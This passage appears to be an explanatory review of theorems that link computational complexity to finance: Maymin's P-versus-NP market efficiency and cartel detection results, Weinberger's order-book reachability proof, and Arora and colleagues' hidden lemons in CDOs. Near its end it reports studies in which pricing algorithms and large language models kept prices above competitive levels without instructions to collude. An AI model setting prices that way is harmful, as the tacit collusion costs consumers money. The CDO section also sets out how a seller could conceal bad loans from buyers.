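It is also unclear who would profit from a consistent set of trades. Suppose the trader bids 100.00 for 100 shares of A and the next-best bid is 99.90. Somebody who already wants to sell those shares gets $10 more from the trader than from the next bidder. That gain doesn't depend on the other orders, so the seller has no reason to look at the rest of the formula. Maymin needs a guaranteed profit that exists exactly when the formula has a solution, but his construction doesn't supply one.

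The trader could offer $1,000 to anyone who fills all the orders consistently, but a reward doesn't give anyone a way to find a solution. A commenter on *Efficient markets and P vs. NP*, a post on the quantum computing blog Quantum Pontiff, made this point, writing that the same method would "program" the market to solve problems of any difficulty. The commenter compared this reasoning to the fallacy that demand creates supply.

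Another commenter imagined a derivative that pays extra if a given computer program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If an efficient market has to price all such derivatives correctly, then no market is efficient, even if P = NP.

Maymin could exclude this case by requiring only that the market find profits that traders can check in polynomial time. But "efficient" would then mean little more than "able to solve every problem in NP", and the theorem would be true almost by definition.

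Weinberger also complains that Maymin neglects the limit order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Maymin assumes that traders can see past orders, but he doesn't model how the exchange matches them, and his construction depends on those details.

### If P = NP

A fast algorithm for every problem in NP would help traders a great deal. For example, they could quickly find the shortest rule that fits a price history. If prices follow a short rule and the history is long enough, the shortest rule that fits is likely to keep working. This is a better argument than Maymin's for the claim that P = NP would make markets efficient, because it gives traders a way to choose among the many strategies with perfect records.

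But the history may not be long enough. Suppose a simple rule earns an extra 0.02 percent a day, or about 5 percent a year, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of about 1 percent. It would take about 10,000 trading days, or 40 years, for the average daily profit to reach two standard errors above zero. A trader can calculate the rule's past profit almost instantly and still not know whether it was luck, and more computing power wouldn't reduce the number of days needed to find out.

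A trader who finds a mispriced share also needs enough capital to profit from it. Suppose a trader correctly works out that a share priced at $60 is worth $50, and sells 100 borrowed shares with $1,000 available to cover losses. If the price rises to $70 before it falls, the trader loses the $1,000 and the broker closes the trade. Economists call obstacles like this limits to arbitrage. Maymin knew the subject well. His doctoral dissertation was titled "Self-Imposed Limits to Arbitrage", according to MoneyScience's *On the nature of genius, trading and hindsight* (2011). In his argument about P and NP, however, investors who find a profitable strategy trade until the profit disappears.

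Traders also need speed to exploit mispricings. If changing dollars into yen and then into euros gives more euros than changing dollars directly, a trader can find the opportunity by multiplying a few exchange rates. Weinberger recalls that when he joined HSBC in 1992, one trader worked full-time on finding these opportunities. Some months later the bank reassigned the trader because its systems were too slow to exploit them regularly. Faster systems can still exploit them sometimes. P = NP would have made no difference here because the calculation was already easy.

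Some economists use a less strict definition of efficiency, under which traders keep searching until the next discovery would cost as much as it earns. Maymin replies that graduate students, hobbyists and day traders will search for free, because they learn from the work even if they fail, and success could make their reputations.

This is a fair point about labour, but volunteers still need data and computers, and they need money to move a price. If finding a pattern takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, volunteers can't reduce that number. They help most with short searches, where the answer to P versus NP matters least.

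Maymin also considers the possibility that P = NP but the polynomial-time algorithm takes something like n¹⁰⁰ steps. He argues that markets would still become efficient eventually, as long as investors' combined computing power kept growing exponentially. This is correct if price histories grow by a fixed number of days each year, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial, although the wait could be very long.

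But the amount of price data has also grown exponentially. Maymin's own figures for the CRSP database imply that it doubled about every 12 years between 1965 and 1989. With an n¹⁰⁰ algorithm, each doubling of the data multiplies the work by 2¹⁰⁰. Computing power would have to double about every six weeks to keep up.

He also makes different assumptions about the growth of computing power on the two sides of the argument. When he argues that P ≠ NP makes markets inefficient, he considers only polynomial growth. If he allowed exponential growth there as well, investors could sometimes keep up even if P ≠ NP. Suppose the best search takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which P ≠ NP doesn't rule out. With 250 new prices a year, the work doubles every four years, so investors whose computing power doubled every two years would eventually catch up.

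### What the momentum returns can show

Maymin's three momentum returns rise from each period to the next, but three unrelated numbers fall in rising order one time in six.

Even a real trend wouldn't show that computational difficulty caused it. Momentum is easy to test, and Jegadeesh and Titman tried only 32 versions of the strategy. If investors overlooked momentum for decades, it wasn't because they had exponentially many strategies to search.

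The same is true of other familiar anomalies. Weinberger mentions the January effect, a tendency for shares to rise in January, and the weekend effect, a tendency for them to fall on Mondays. Finding either takes little more than sorting returns by date. He reports that traders have since eliminated both. This suggests people can overlook a pattern for a long time, but not that the pattern was hard to compute.

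Maymin could fairly reply that economists only know about the anomalies somebody has found, which will tend to be the ones that are easy to find. So economists can't use the returns to a known strategy to test his prediction about undiscovered anomalies.

### The cost of searching

A narrower point about computing time still holds. Suppose a profitable pattern involves ten particular shares out of 3,000, and the quickest way to find it is to test every group of ten. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ such groups, so a billion machines, each testing a billion groups a second, would need about 500 years to test them all.

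Grossman and Stiglitz showed that prices must stay wrong by enough for traders to recover the cost of becoming informed. Here no trader could pay that cost, so the pattern could remain in public prices indefinitely. If P ≠ NP, no general method can make every search of this kind quick, though any particular search may have a shortcut.

A commenter on Quantum Pontiff who works in trading compared perfect efficiency to absolute zero, which physicists can approach but never reach. The comparison suits the narrower point, since traders can remove one pattern after another but can never check that none is left. Maymin recommends that future tests of efficiency include a model of the market's computation alongside the usual model of normal returns. That recommendation doesn't depend on his theorem or on whether P = NP.

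## Which later theorems build on the claim, and do they stand?

If Maymin's 2011 theorem is right and P ≠ NP, no market is fully efficient, but some might come close. In *On the O'Donnell Algorithm for NP-Complete Problems* (2016), da Costa and Doria argue that "almost efficient" markets exist under a condition from mathematical logic, an idea Doria also developed with Carlos Cosenza. Two more theorems followed in 2026. Weinberger argues that using all of a market's information is even harder than an NP-complete problem, and concludes that markets are efficient in practice. Maymin argues that a market can be efficient or competitive, but not both. Each proof has gaps, and only Weinberger's is easy to repair.

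### "Almost efficient" markets

Doria and his co-authors use a very simple market. A trader makes k moves in a row, each a purchase or a sale, so there are 2ᵏ possible runs, each of which gains or loses. If "buy" means true and "sell" means false, a list of the runs that gain is the truth table of a logical formula with k variables. The trader sees the formula and has to find a run that makes it true. The market counts as efficient if a polynomial-time algorithm can always find one.

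There are no prices in this market, and no rivals whose trades could remove a profit. "Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP" then just restates the fact that satisfiability is NP-complete. Even that depends on how one writes the formula. Doria and Cosenza write it as a list of alternatives, such as

(buy first, buy second, sell third) or (sell first, buy second, buy third).

The trader can read a winning run from the first alternative, so this market is easy whether or not P = NP. The theorem requires formulas like those in 3-SAT, where every clause must hold at once. Rewriting a formula from one form into the other can make it exponentially longer.

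O'Donnell's algorithm, from 1979, searches for a solution by going through a list of all polynomial-time programs, each with a timer that stops it after a set polynomial number of steps. It gives the formula to the first program and checks the answer, which can be done quickly. If the answer is wrong, it moves on to the second program, and so on.

The search's running time depends on how far down the list of programs it has to go. If program 7 makes its first mistake on formula number one trillion, the search never has to go past program 7 for any earlier formula. Let f(m) be the first formula that program m gets wrong. *On a total function which overtakes all total recursive functions* explains that P ≠ NP is true exactly when f(m) exists for every m, because then every fast program gets some formula wrong.

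For a formula of length n, let m be the first program whose first mistake comes later in the list of formulas. The search then takes at most about

m × (nᵐ + m) steps.

This running time isn't polynomial, because the exponent m can grow with the formula. But if f grows extremely fast, m grows extremely slowly. Ackermann's function, a standard example of fast growth, begins 1, 3, 7, 61, and its fifth value has more digits than anyone could write down. If f grew that fast, m would never exceed 5 for a formula that fits on a computer. Da Costa and Doria call such running times "almost polynomial".

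Their condition for this concerns Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, or PRA, a weak formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. PRA cannot prove that a function always has a value if the function grows as fast as Ackermann's. Suppose P ≠ NP is true but PRA can't prove it. Then PRA can't prove that f(m) always exists, and Doria and his co-authors infer that f must grow too fast for PRA. (Da Costa and Doria's abstract asks only for a proof of P ≠ NP in a theory stronger than PRA. That isn't enough, because a stronger theory also proves everything that PRA does.)

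The inference has a gap, because PRA could fail for another reason. Suppose f(m) is below 2ᵐ for every m. A computer can confirm this for any single m by checking finitely many formulas, but PRA might have no proof that covers every m. Then f would grow slowly, and O'Donnell's algorithm would not be guaranteed to beat exhaustive search. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi were more careful in a 1991 result. As Urquhart (2008) summarizes it in *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, if somebody proves independence using the standard techniques, which rely on how fast functions grow, then satisfiability has a nearly polynomial algorithm.

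Even then, f need not always grow fast. In *On the consistency of P=NP with fragments of ZFC*, da Costa and Doria describe a closely related function as exceeding slower-growing ones "infinitely many times", which is weaker than staying above them. O'Donnell's algorithm could run in almost polynomial time for some formula lengths and very slowly for others. If a market contains no winning run, every program on the list fails, so the trader must either try all 2ᵏ runs or know in advance how far down the list to go.

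There is little reason to think the condition holds. Da Costa and Doria claimed in 2000 that P = NP is consistent with Peano arithmetic, a stronger system than PRA, which would mean that Peano arithmetic can't prove P ≠ NP. Schindler, in *A note on an alleged proof of the relative consistency of P=NP*, argued that a key step was probably false. According to that step, programs that begin by computing a huge number come early in the list of programs. But each program's timer has to allow for that computation, and the timer setting is part of the program's code, so these programs come very late. Schindler added that the same reasoning would make it consistent that every NP problem can be solved in a fixed number of steps, however long the input.

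*On Exact and Approximate Solutions for Hard Problems* calls the independence of P = NP the "da Costa-Doria conjecture". In a reply to Urquhart under the same title, Timothy Chow saw no reason to believe that P ≠ NP is independent of Peano arithmetic. He would have had some reason if NP problems seemed to take only slightly more than polynomial time, but he knew of nobody who suspected that.

### Predicting the order book

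PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try every possible solution in turn and reuse the same memory each time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. Most experts expect these problems to be harder than NP-complete ones, although nobody has even proved that P and PSPACE differ.

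Weinberger's reachability problem is to determine whether a market will ever reach a particular state, given its current state and the orders waiting to enter it. One example is whether a given order will ever execute. The problem follows from his objection that a trade earns nothing until the trader closes it.

To show that reachability is hard, Weinberger uses an exchange to simulate a Minsky machine, a simple theoretical computer that stores whole numbers in registers. The machine can add one to a register, and it can subtract one or report that the register is already at zero. These operations are enough to run any program. Each register is represented by a security, and the number in it is how many shares are on offer at a certain price, say $10.00.

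- To add one, the trader offers another share at $10.00.
- To subtract one, the trader offers a share at $10.01 and then sends an order to buy one share for at most $10.01. If a share was on offer at $10.00, the purchase takes that one, and the register falls by one. If not, the purchase goes through at $10.01, which tells the trader that the register was at zero.

The trader's order-routing software then chooses the next order based on the price of the last purchase. Weinberger says most exchanges don't offer this kind of conditional trading but that large brokers' routing systems do.

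Weinberger's construction contains a slip. In his table, the software waits for the new $10.00 offer to execute before it continues. But an executed offer is no longer in the order book, so the register wouldn't have gone up. The software should continue as soon as the exchange accepts the offer. Weinberger credits Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude with suggesting the Minsky machine and checking the manuscript, and says he checked their contributions line by line.

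The last step of the proof is also incomplete. If the registers can hold any number, no algorithm can always tell whether a given order will execute. Weinberger limits the number and size of orders and says that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete by definition. The limit puts the problem in PSPACE, but it doesn't show that the problem is as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. With two securities and at most 1,000 shares of each on offer, for instance, the registers have only about a million possible states, and a computer could check them all.

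Restricting each register to a single bit, so that a security has either no shares or one, fixes this. Then 60 securities store 60 bits, and the orders can simulate any program that uses 60 bits of memory. The list of instructions stays short even though the number of possible states doubles with each added security. With this change, reachability is PSPACE-complete.

It is much less clear that this makes real markets hard to predict. The construction works only if a trader buys their own shares, which exchanges often prevent, and everyone else leaves those shares alone. It also requires instructions that loop back to earlier ones. If each order could be used only once, a computer could answer the question by following the list to the end.

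The hard cases can also take a very long time to play out. A 60-bit program can run for about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million orders a second. A trader usually wants to know what will happen in the next hour. If that hour contains ten million orders, and the trader knows them all and the rules behind them, simulating it takes roughly ten million steps. The trader's real difficulty is that much of this information is hidden. Weinberger himself cites an estimate that "iceberg" orders, which show only part of their size, made up more than a quarter of the volume in one S&P 500 futures contract on a day in June 2019.

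Weinberger and Maymin draw opposite conclusions from computational hardness because only Maymin counts a profit that nobody can find as an inefficiency. Weinberger reasons that markets are "computationally efficient" because nobody can process all of a market's information.

But Weinberger's conclusion doesn't follow from his theorem, even under his own definition. Profiting from part of what the order book implies may be easy even if working out all of it is impossible. For example, a trader who notices that a share rises every Friday doesn't need to predict any other order. Weinberger accepts that some traders profit in this way. He cites the Medallion fund, which earned an average of 39.9 percent a year after fees from 1989 to 2022, and expects the participants with the most computing power to keep an advantage.

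### Efficient or competitive?

Maymin's 2026 theorem is about firms that collude to keep prices high. Each member of a cartel can gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price slightly and taking customers from the others, so the agreement lasts only if members can catch and punish cheats, for example with a price war. In 1964, George Stigler identified secret price-cutting as the main difficulty for cartels. Maymin's new idea is that catching a cheat can take too much computation.

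In his model, demand depends on a hidden state, such as whether consumers feel rich or poor this month. After each period every firm sees all the prices and all the quantities sold, but not the state. The quantities also contain some random noise. The cartel's agreement is a rule σ that assigns a set of prices to each state. The *collusion detection problem* asks whether there is some state θ that fits the observed prices p and quantities, and for which

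p = σ(θ).

If there is, the firms may all have kept to the agreement. If there isn't, somebody cheated.

Maymin proves that this problem is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it. Each clause of the formula becomes a firm with one product. Each way of setting the variables to true or false becomes a possible state of demand, so n variables give 2ⁿ states. A firm sells one extra unit if the state satisfies its clause. All the firms agree to charge the same price in every state. If every firm reports the extra unit and the noise is too small to explain it, a state fits these sales only if it satisfies every clause. Finding out whether such a state exists therefore means finding out whether the formula can be satisfied.

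The translation is correct, but the hard question is unrelated to cheating, which is easy to detect because everyone can see the prices and knows the agreed price. If the agreed price is $20, a firm that charges $19 has cheated. With a million firms, a computer could check for cheating with a million comparisons, without knowing anything about demand.

The formal definition can even wrongly imply that a firm cheated. In the earlier example of the unsolvable formula made of all eight clauses on three variables, every state violates one clause, so one of the eight firms always misses out on the extra unit. If the data showed all eight with the extra unit, Maymin's definition would imply that a firm had cheated, although all eight had charged exactly the agreed price. The sensible conclusion would be that the sales figures or the model of demand were wrong.

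Detection might be harder if the agreed price changed with demand. In Maymin's example, two firms agree to charge 7 when demand is high and 4 when it is low. (His demand equation gives 10.5 and 4.5, but this doesn't affect the point.) One firm charges 5.5, which is cheating in either state because it matches neither agreed price, yet Maymin writes that the other firm can't be sure of this unless it knows the state of demand. A firm that wanted to hide its cheating would charge 4 when demand was high and pretend that demand was low.

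A more basic problem with this agreement is that no firm observes the state. The firms can't charge 7 when demand is high if they don't know it is high. They can only agree on prices that depend on what they have all seen, such as past prices and sales, and then any departure from the agreement is visible. Cheating could be hard to detect if each firm had private information about demand, but Maymin doesn't develop that version.

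The two halves of his proof also use different agreements. His argument that detection is hard uses an agreed price that never changes, but his argument that firms can cheat undetected has them charge a weighted average of the prices agreed for different states. If the agreed price is always $20, that average is also $20, so charging it isn't cheating.

### Is detection hard in typical markets?

NP-hardness would mean only that detection is hard in some markets. Maymin therefore adds Assumption 6, that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, solves the detection problem in the market under study with a probability noticeably above one half. This is average-case hardness, which goes beyond P ≠ NP.

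The assumption doesn't specify how often firms cheat. If they never do, an algorithm that always answers "nobody cheated" is always right. If they cheat half the time, the assumption fails in the market that Maymin built from 3-SAT, because comparing prices gives the right answer every time.

Maymin argues that the assumption still holds "generically". He describes demand with a list of real numbers, such as the effect of one product's price on another's sales. He claims that detection is easy only for a set of lists with measure zero, meaning that a list picked at random would almost never be in that set.

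Maymin's 3-SAT translation doesn't show that P ≠ NP implies nearly all cases are hard. It produces one market for each formula and doesn't establish how hard the markets in between are. Even if it produced hard markets over one range of numbers, detection could still be easy over another. If P ≠ NP did imply that nearly all cases were hard, Maymin would have found a way to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness, which complexity theorists have long tried and failed to do for NP-complete problems.

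Measure zero is the wrong test in any case. A computer can only receive numbers that somebody can write down, such as 0.25 or 2/3, and the fractions have measure zero among the real numbers. So the claim could be true even if detection were easy in every market that can be described with fractions.

Maymin compares his assumption to the ones cryptographers make. Cryptographers also rely on problems that nobody has proved hard, but they choose the problems carefully, and other people spend decades trying to break them. The collusion detection problem has had no comparable scrutiny.

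### From collusion to impossibility

Maymin argues that if P = NP, firms can catch cheats and work out the best punishment. He then applies the folk theorem, the game theory result that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. This shows only that collusion is possible. If every firm expects the others to charge the competitive price in every period, no firm gains by charging a different price, whether or not P = NP.

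The claim that no market is both efficient and competitive combines the 2011 theorem, which has the flaws already described, with the statement that competition requires P ≠ NP. Maymin supports this by citing the half of his new theorem in which P ≠ NP leads to competition, but that is the converse of the statement. So the claim doesn't follow even if both theorems are true.

The coin-toss market is also a counterexample if the asset is wheat sold by thousands of farms, each too small to affect the price. The farms compete, and nobody can profit from past prices.

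### What happens when AI sets prices

Maymin uses the theorem to predict what will happen as firms hand pricing over to AI. He defines each firm's computational capacity as the size of the largest detection problem it can solve, and describes three regimes.

| Firms' capacity | What Maymin predicts |
|---|---|
| Too low to detect cheating | Competitive prices |
| Enough to detect some cheating | Collusion interrupted by price wars |
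| Enough for every firm to detect cheating | Lasting monopoly prices |

He expects AI to move markets down this table, with more complex markets moving later. He therefore suggests that regulators make markets harder to compute, for instance by encouraging product variety, staggering price changes or requiring firms to use different algorithms. He also warns that publishing more data about prices and sales could help firms collude.

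AI can't change whether P = NP, so this account is about the size of problem that firms can handle. That is reasonable to study and doesn't depend on his main theorem. But if detection only means comparing public prices with an agreed price, firms passed the threshold long before AI.

The evidence he cites doesn't support a computational threshold either. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple trial-and-error pricing programs learned to keep prices high by punishing each other's cuts. Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that large language models set prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Assad and colleagues linked pricing algorithms to a 9 percent rise in margins at German petrol stations. These are good reasons to worry about algorithmic collusion, but petrol stations display their prices publicly, so a rival can notice a price cut without solving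 an NP-hard problem.

Maymin's discussion of approximate detection weakens his theorem further. He argues that patient firms can sustain partial collusion if they have a fast test for cheating that is right more than half the time. A single test that is right 60 percent of the time would set off many needless price wars. But if its errors are independent and a cheat keeps cheating, the majority result of tests over 100 periods would be right about 98 percent of the time.

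He writes that AI systems already do much better than one half in real markets, though he gives no measurements. If he is right, Assumption 6 is false in those markets, and his argument that P ≠ NP keeps them competitive no longer applies. He also concedes that firms in simple markets could collude by following an easy rule, such as matching the leading firm's price. The agreement in his 3-SAT market is even simpler, because everyone always charges the same price.

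Detecting collusion is harder for an outside authority, which has to work out why prices moved, than for a cartel member, which only has to see whether a rival kept to a price they both know. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) explains that when rivals' prices move together, the firms may be colluding or each may be responding sensibly to the same change in the market. This ambiguity is one reason the law permits traditional tacit collusion, in which firms match each other's prices without an express agreement. Sethi argues that the reasons for permitting it don't carry over to algorithms.

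Maymin's paper has drawn little public response, and the post on Marginal Revolution only reprinted the abstract without discussing the proof.

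## How can a seller hide bad loans where no buyer can find them?

A seller who designs a security can build a hard computational problem into a market that might not otherwise contain one. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2009, revised 2012), Arora and colleagues work out how a bank could do this with pools of loans like those that lost much of their value in the 2008 financial crisis. The buyers in their model know the true default rates and can see what goes into every pool on sale, but they don't know which kinds of loan are bad and have limited time to compute.

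### Lemons

The argument begins with used cars, whose quality the owner knows and a buyer usually doesn't. Suppose the cars in a town are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. At $600, the cars on offer are worth an average of $450 to buyers, who refuse again. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that no price leads to any trade in this example, although both sides could gain from the sale of every car.

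Trade resumes if sellers want cash badly enough. Say a working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer and one car in five is worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. The owner of a working car will accept $800 only if they value the car at least $200 less than the buyer does, perhaps because they are moving away and need the money. Arora and colleagues call this $200 the lemon cost. The higher it is, the fewer worthwhile sales take place.

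### Selling the safe part

A bank that wants to sell its mortgages is in the same position as the car owners, because it knows more about the loans than the buyers do. DeMarzo (1997), in *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, studied what such a seller should do. The bank can show that it believes in an asset by keeping part of it. Let x be the asset's expected value given what the bank knows, x₀ the lowest value that buyers think possible, and δ the value to the bank today of a dollar it will receive later. In equilibrium the bank sells a fraction

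q = (x/x₀)^(−1/(1−δ))

of the asset. If δ is 0.9 and the asset is worth 10 percent more than the worst case, the bank sells only 39 percent of it. It could have used the cash from the other 61 percent, but buyers would not believe in the asset if the bank sold more.

Putting the loans into one pool and selling shares in it makes this worse, because the bank can no longer sell all of its bad loans and only a little of its good ones. DeMarzo found that the gain comes from dividing the pool's income into tranches. The senior tranche has first claim on the income, and the junior tranche gets whatever is left, so it takes the first losses. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security of this kind.

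Take 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, with the first $80 million going to the senior tranche. The pool should yield $90 million if the default rate is 10 percent and $85 million if it is 15 percent. A buyer who is wrong about the rate misjudges the whole pool by $5 million but the senior tranche by only about $150,000, because that tranche loses money only when more than 20 borrowers default. (The example is from Arora and colleagues, who say the senior tranche still pays in full roughly 99.9 percent of the time at the 15 percent rate. The correct figure is about 93 percent. Their figure is right for the 10 percent rate.)

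DeMarzo proved that if the loans' risks are independent, a large enough pool supports an almost riskless senior tranche. The bank's private information then hardly affects the tranche's value, and the bank's lemon cost shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The bank still can't get cash for any value its loans have above the worst case, and pooling doesn't help at all if the remaining risks are perfectly correlated.

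### Many pools

The bank in DeMarzo's model sells one security, but a large bank sells many and has to decide which loans to put in each. Arora and colleagues study a bank that makes this decision in its own interest.

Loans fall into classes, such as loans made in New Jersey to borrowers within a certain range of credit scores. Each loan in a good class has an even chance of paying, while every loan in a lemon class defaults. Buyers know that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n, but only the bank knows how many there are and which ones. The last column of the table gives sizes for an example used throughout this section.

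| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | asset classes | 1,000,000 |
| n | half the largest possible number of lemon classes | 10,000 |
| M | CDOs | 100,000 |
| D | loans in each CDO, all from different classes | 10,000 |
| C = MD/N | loans in each class | 1,000 |

Each loan goes into exactly one CDO. Most of the analysis uses "binary" CDOs, which pay a fixed amount if the number of defaults stays within a limit and nothing otherwise. An ordinary senior tranche loses value gradually once defaults pass the limit. Arora, Barak and colleagues explain in *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* that the binary CDO's sudden drop is meant to represent what happens when losses lead to a downgrade of the security's credit rating. The model makes the crude assumptions that some loans always default and that each of the others has an even chance of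 defaulting, but the 2012 version of the paper includes a proof that the results carry over to the Gaussian copula, a standard industry model of correlated defaults.

A small example shows why the sorting matters. A bank has twelve classes of loans, A to L, with two loans in each, and sells six CDOs of four loans each. Classes A, B and C are lemons.

| CDO | Shuffled honestly | Rigged |
|---|---|---|
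| 1 | **A** D G J | D E G J |
| 2 | **B** E H K | **A B C** H |
| 3 | **C** F I L | F H I L |
| 4 | **A** E I K | D F J K |
| 5 | **B** F G L | **A B C** K |
| 6 | **C** D H J | E G I L |

Suppose a CDO pays unless all four of its loans default. In the honest arrangement, every CDO has one lemon, so each has a 1 in 8 chance of failing because its three good loans also default. On average, 0.75 of the six CDOs fail. In the rigged arrangement, CDOs 2 and 5 each fail half the time and the others 1 time in 16, for an average of 1.25 failures, so the bank pays out less on average for the same 24 loans.

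### How few lemons it takes

In a CDO with 10,000 good loans, about 5,000 will default, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2, or 50. If the CDO's limit is 5,150 defaults, three standard deviations above the average, it has about a 1 in 740 chance of failing.

Suppose the seller replaces t of the good loans with lemons. Half of the replaced loans would have defaulted anyway, so the expected number of defaults rises by t/2.

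| Lemons in the CDO | Expected defaults | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2% |
| 300 | 5,150 | 50% |
| 600 | 5,300 | 99.9% |

Six hundred lemons, or 6√D, make up 6 percent of the loans in this CDO and turn an almost safe security into one that almost certainly fails. In a CDO of a million loans, 6√D is 6,000, or 0.6 percent. Pooling makes the number of defaults predictable, so the bank can set the limit close to the average, but then a small excess of lemons is enough to push defaults past it. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which a bloc of about √n of the n voters has a good chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes at random.

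A few lemons in a CDO do little harm, and once a CDO is nearly certain to fail, adding more has little effect. The bank therefore does best by choosing m of its CDOs, putting a small multiple of √D lemons in each, and keeping lemons out of the others as far as it can. Arora and colleagues call the chosen group a booby trap.

In this model, a bank that keeps the junior tranches doesn't protect investors by doing so, though they often find it reassuring because those tranches lose money first. The loans yield the same total on average however the bank arranges them, so the junior tranches gain whatever the senior tranches lose through the rigging. Concentrating the lemons in a few CDOs wipes out the junior tranches of those CDOs, but the bank gains more than it loses there from the junior tranches of the others.

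### A dense patch in a graph

A network can represent the composition of the whole portfolio, with one row of points for the CDOs and another for the asset classes. A line connects a CDO to a class whenever the CDO contains a loan from that class. This kind of network, with two rows and lines only between them, is called a bipartite graph. Every CDO has D lines, and every class has C.

If the bank shuffles its loans honestly, the lines fall roughly at random. If it plants a booby trap, the m trapped CDOs have unusually many lines to the lemon classes. Complexity theorists call these CDOs and classes, together with the lines between them, a dense subgraph. In the small example, it consists of CDOs 2 and 5 and classes A, B and C, with all six possible lines present. Anybody can find it because no other pair of CDOs shares three classes.

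A buyer with unlimited computing power can always rule out a trap without knowing which classes are lemons. The buyer lists every possible set of 2n classes and checks whether any group of m CDOs draws on that set too heavily. Random shuffling almost never produces such a patch by accident, so if the buyer finds none, the portfolio is safe, and if the buyer finds one, the bank can't plausibly blame chance. (This works only if 2n is well below md, the number of lemon loans in the trap. Otherwise the lemon group would be large enough to contain d classes from each of any m CDOs, and every random portfolio would seem to have a trap.)

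Real buyers can't check every possible set of lemons. With only 1,000 classes and 20 lemons, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets. Arora and colleagues assume that no quicker method exists.

### The dense subgraph assumption

Let R be the distribution of portfolios in which each CDO takes its D loans from random classes. Let P be the distribution in which the bank picks a secret set of 2n classes and a secret set of m CDOs, gives each of those CDOs d loans from the secret classes, and fills everything else at random. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell whether a portfolio came from R or P.

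The assumption covers portfolios that grow without limit while four conditions hold, for some fixed δ > 0:

- N grows more slowly than MD, so the number of loans in each class keeps rising.
- (md²/n)² grows more slowly than MD²/N, which keeps the trap from being too conspicuous.
- n grows at least as fast as N^(0.5+δ), and m at least as fast as M^(0.5+δ), so the trap isn't too small.
- d grows no faster than √D, ignoring logarithmic factors.

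The assumption is that, under these conditions, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the distributions R and P with any fixed advantage over guessing, which makes them computationally indistinguishable.

This assumption is about the average case, which makes it stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, buyers could find traps quickly, because it is easy to check that a given set of classes and CDOs forms a dense patch. Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post about the result, describes the buyer's task as an NP-complete problem, but NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. Barak explains in a comment on the post that the assumption, if true, applies to exactly the portfolios in question.

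Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had already proposed a version of this assumption as a basis for cryptography, though with smaller planted patches and alongside a second assumption. For their financial result, Arora and colleagues chose nearly the strongest form that known algorithms allowed. They point out that a better algorithm would reduce their estimates of the damage.

If the assumption is true, no feasible method can price both kinds of portfolio correctly, even though the portfolio's contents and the list of what each CDO contains are public. A buyer who pays the same for each must overpay for the rigged one, underpay for the honest one, or both.

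### How much the trap costs

For a financial product F, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as

Δ = E[yield of F with no lemons] − min E[yield of F with 2n lemon classes],

where the minimum is over all the ways the bank could choose which classes to make the lemons. It measures how much the product's value can depend on something only the bank knows. For a buyer who owns the loans directly, the lemon cost is n, because each of the 2n lemon classes would have yielded ½ on average if it had been good.

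The table lists the lemon costs for different products, leaving out constants and smaller terms. A buyer with unlimited computing power can insist on a portfolio without a trap and so face only the costs in the middle column, but a polynomial-time buyer can't rule out the costs in the right-hand column.

| Product | No trap | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n·N/(M√D) | n·√(N/M) |
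| Tranched CDOs | n·N/(MD) | n·√(N/(MD)) |
| CDO of binary CDOs | close to 0 | N/4 |
| CDO of tranched CDOs | close to 0 | n·√(N/(MD)) |

The figure for trapped binary CDOs is the number of trapped CDOs times the loss on each. With d at about √D, the second condition of the dense subgraph assumption limits the seller to trapping about n√(M/N) CDOs. Each was supposed to pay about N/M, again ignoring constants, and now pays nothing, so the total loss is about n√(N/M). When there are more asset classes than CDOs, this is greater than n, so a product meant to protect buyers from lemons leaves them more exposed than if they had bought the loans themselves.

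That result applies only to products with a sudden drop in value. With ordinary tranches, a loan that defaults can never cost investors more than the loan was worth, so the lemon cost can't exceed n. A trap still raises it. If each class has 1,000 loans, the lemon cost is about n/1,000 with honest pooling and about n/32 with a trap, though even the higher figure is much lower than it would be without the CDOs. Arora and colleagues argue that the binary case matters because insurance on a pool of debt tends to behave the same way. As soon as the pool makes any loss, a downgrade or a lawsuit can follow, and the price can fall by much more than the loss.

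A CDO of CDOs, or CDO², applies the same idea twice. It takes all M binary CDOs as its assets and pays N/4 unless too many of them fail. Both in honest and in rigged portfolios, the number that fail is very predictable, so the bank can set the limit halfway between the two expected numbers. An honest CDO² then almost always pays and a rigged one almost never does. The buyer of a rigged CDO² loses nearly everything, although only a small share of the CDOs inside it contain extra lemons. (The sizes that the paper uses for this case put the trap right at the edge of the second condition, even ignoring constants. A slightly smaller trap would satisfy it.)

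Traders already considered CDOs of CDOs more complex than CDOs, but they had no clear definition of complexity. It can be defined as the extra lemon cost that a hidden trap can cause. By this definition, binary CDOs of CDOs are also more complex than binary CDOs.

### Honest sellers pay too

Sensible buyers who can't rule out rigging will assume it has happened and pay less. The bank then has to show its confidence by keeping more of the assets it would otherwise sell, as in DeMarzo's model, and this costs it money even if it would never rig anything.

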